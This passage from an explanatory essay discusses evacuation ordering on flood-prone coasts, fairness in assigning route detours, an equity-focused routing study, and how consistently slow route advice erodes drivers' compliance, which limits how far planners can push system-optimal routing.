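Evacuating the nearest group first gives a much lower average evacuation time, and the clearance time is 45 minutes in either order. But if water reaches the farthest homes after ten minutes, this order leaves the people there at home when the flood arrives. On a coast, the people farthest from the inland exits are often in the most danger. There, the zones in most danger should leave first, as long as people further inland can wait safely, even though this raises the average evacuation time.

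A program that gives route advice can reduce total delay by learning which drivers are most likely to accept detours and assigning the detours to them, but the most cooperative drivers would then end up with the slowest roads. Choosing at random who gets a detour within each neighbourhood would spread the burden.

Planners could also measure the inequality directly. In *Routing Guidance for Emerging Transportation Systems with Improved Dynamic Trip Equity*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) scored everyday trips by time, cost and convenience, and chose routes that made the scores more equal. In a simulation of 1,000 vehicles in Boston, their measure of equity was about 11.4 percent higher than when everyone took the shortest route. Equal trips may be the wrong aim in an evacuation, though, because some people have much less time than others.

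Advice that slows people down can also make later advice less effective. In the model by Guo and colleagues, each group's record of past performance gets worse whenever the recommended route turns out more than 5 percent slower than the usual one. With the same familiarity and congestion as before, and equally fast routes, an hour of consistently bad advice reduces compliance with route recommendations from 65 to 56 percent, while an hour of good advice raises it to 70 percent. Guo and colleagues chose the model's weights, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than predict its size. The effect may be larger across storms, since some people stayed home for Ike because they remembered the traffic before Rita.

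This limits how much planners can ask of selfish drivers. In the two-road example, the optimal plan sends half the cars down a road 50 percent slower than the highway, so each of those recommendations would count as bad advice by that 5 percent standard. A planner who stayed within 5 percent would protect drivers' trust but achieve only 27 percent of the possible saving.
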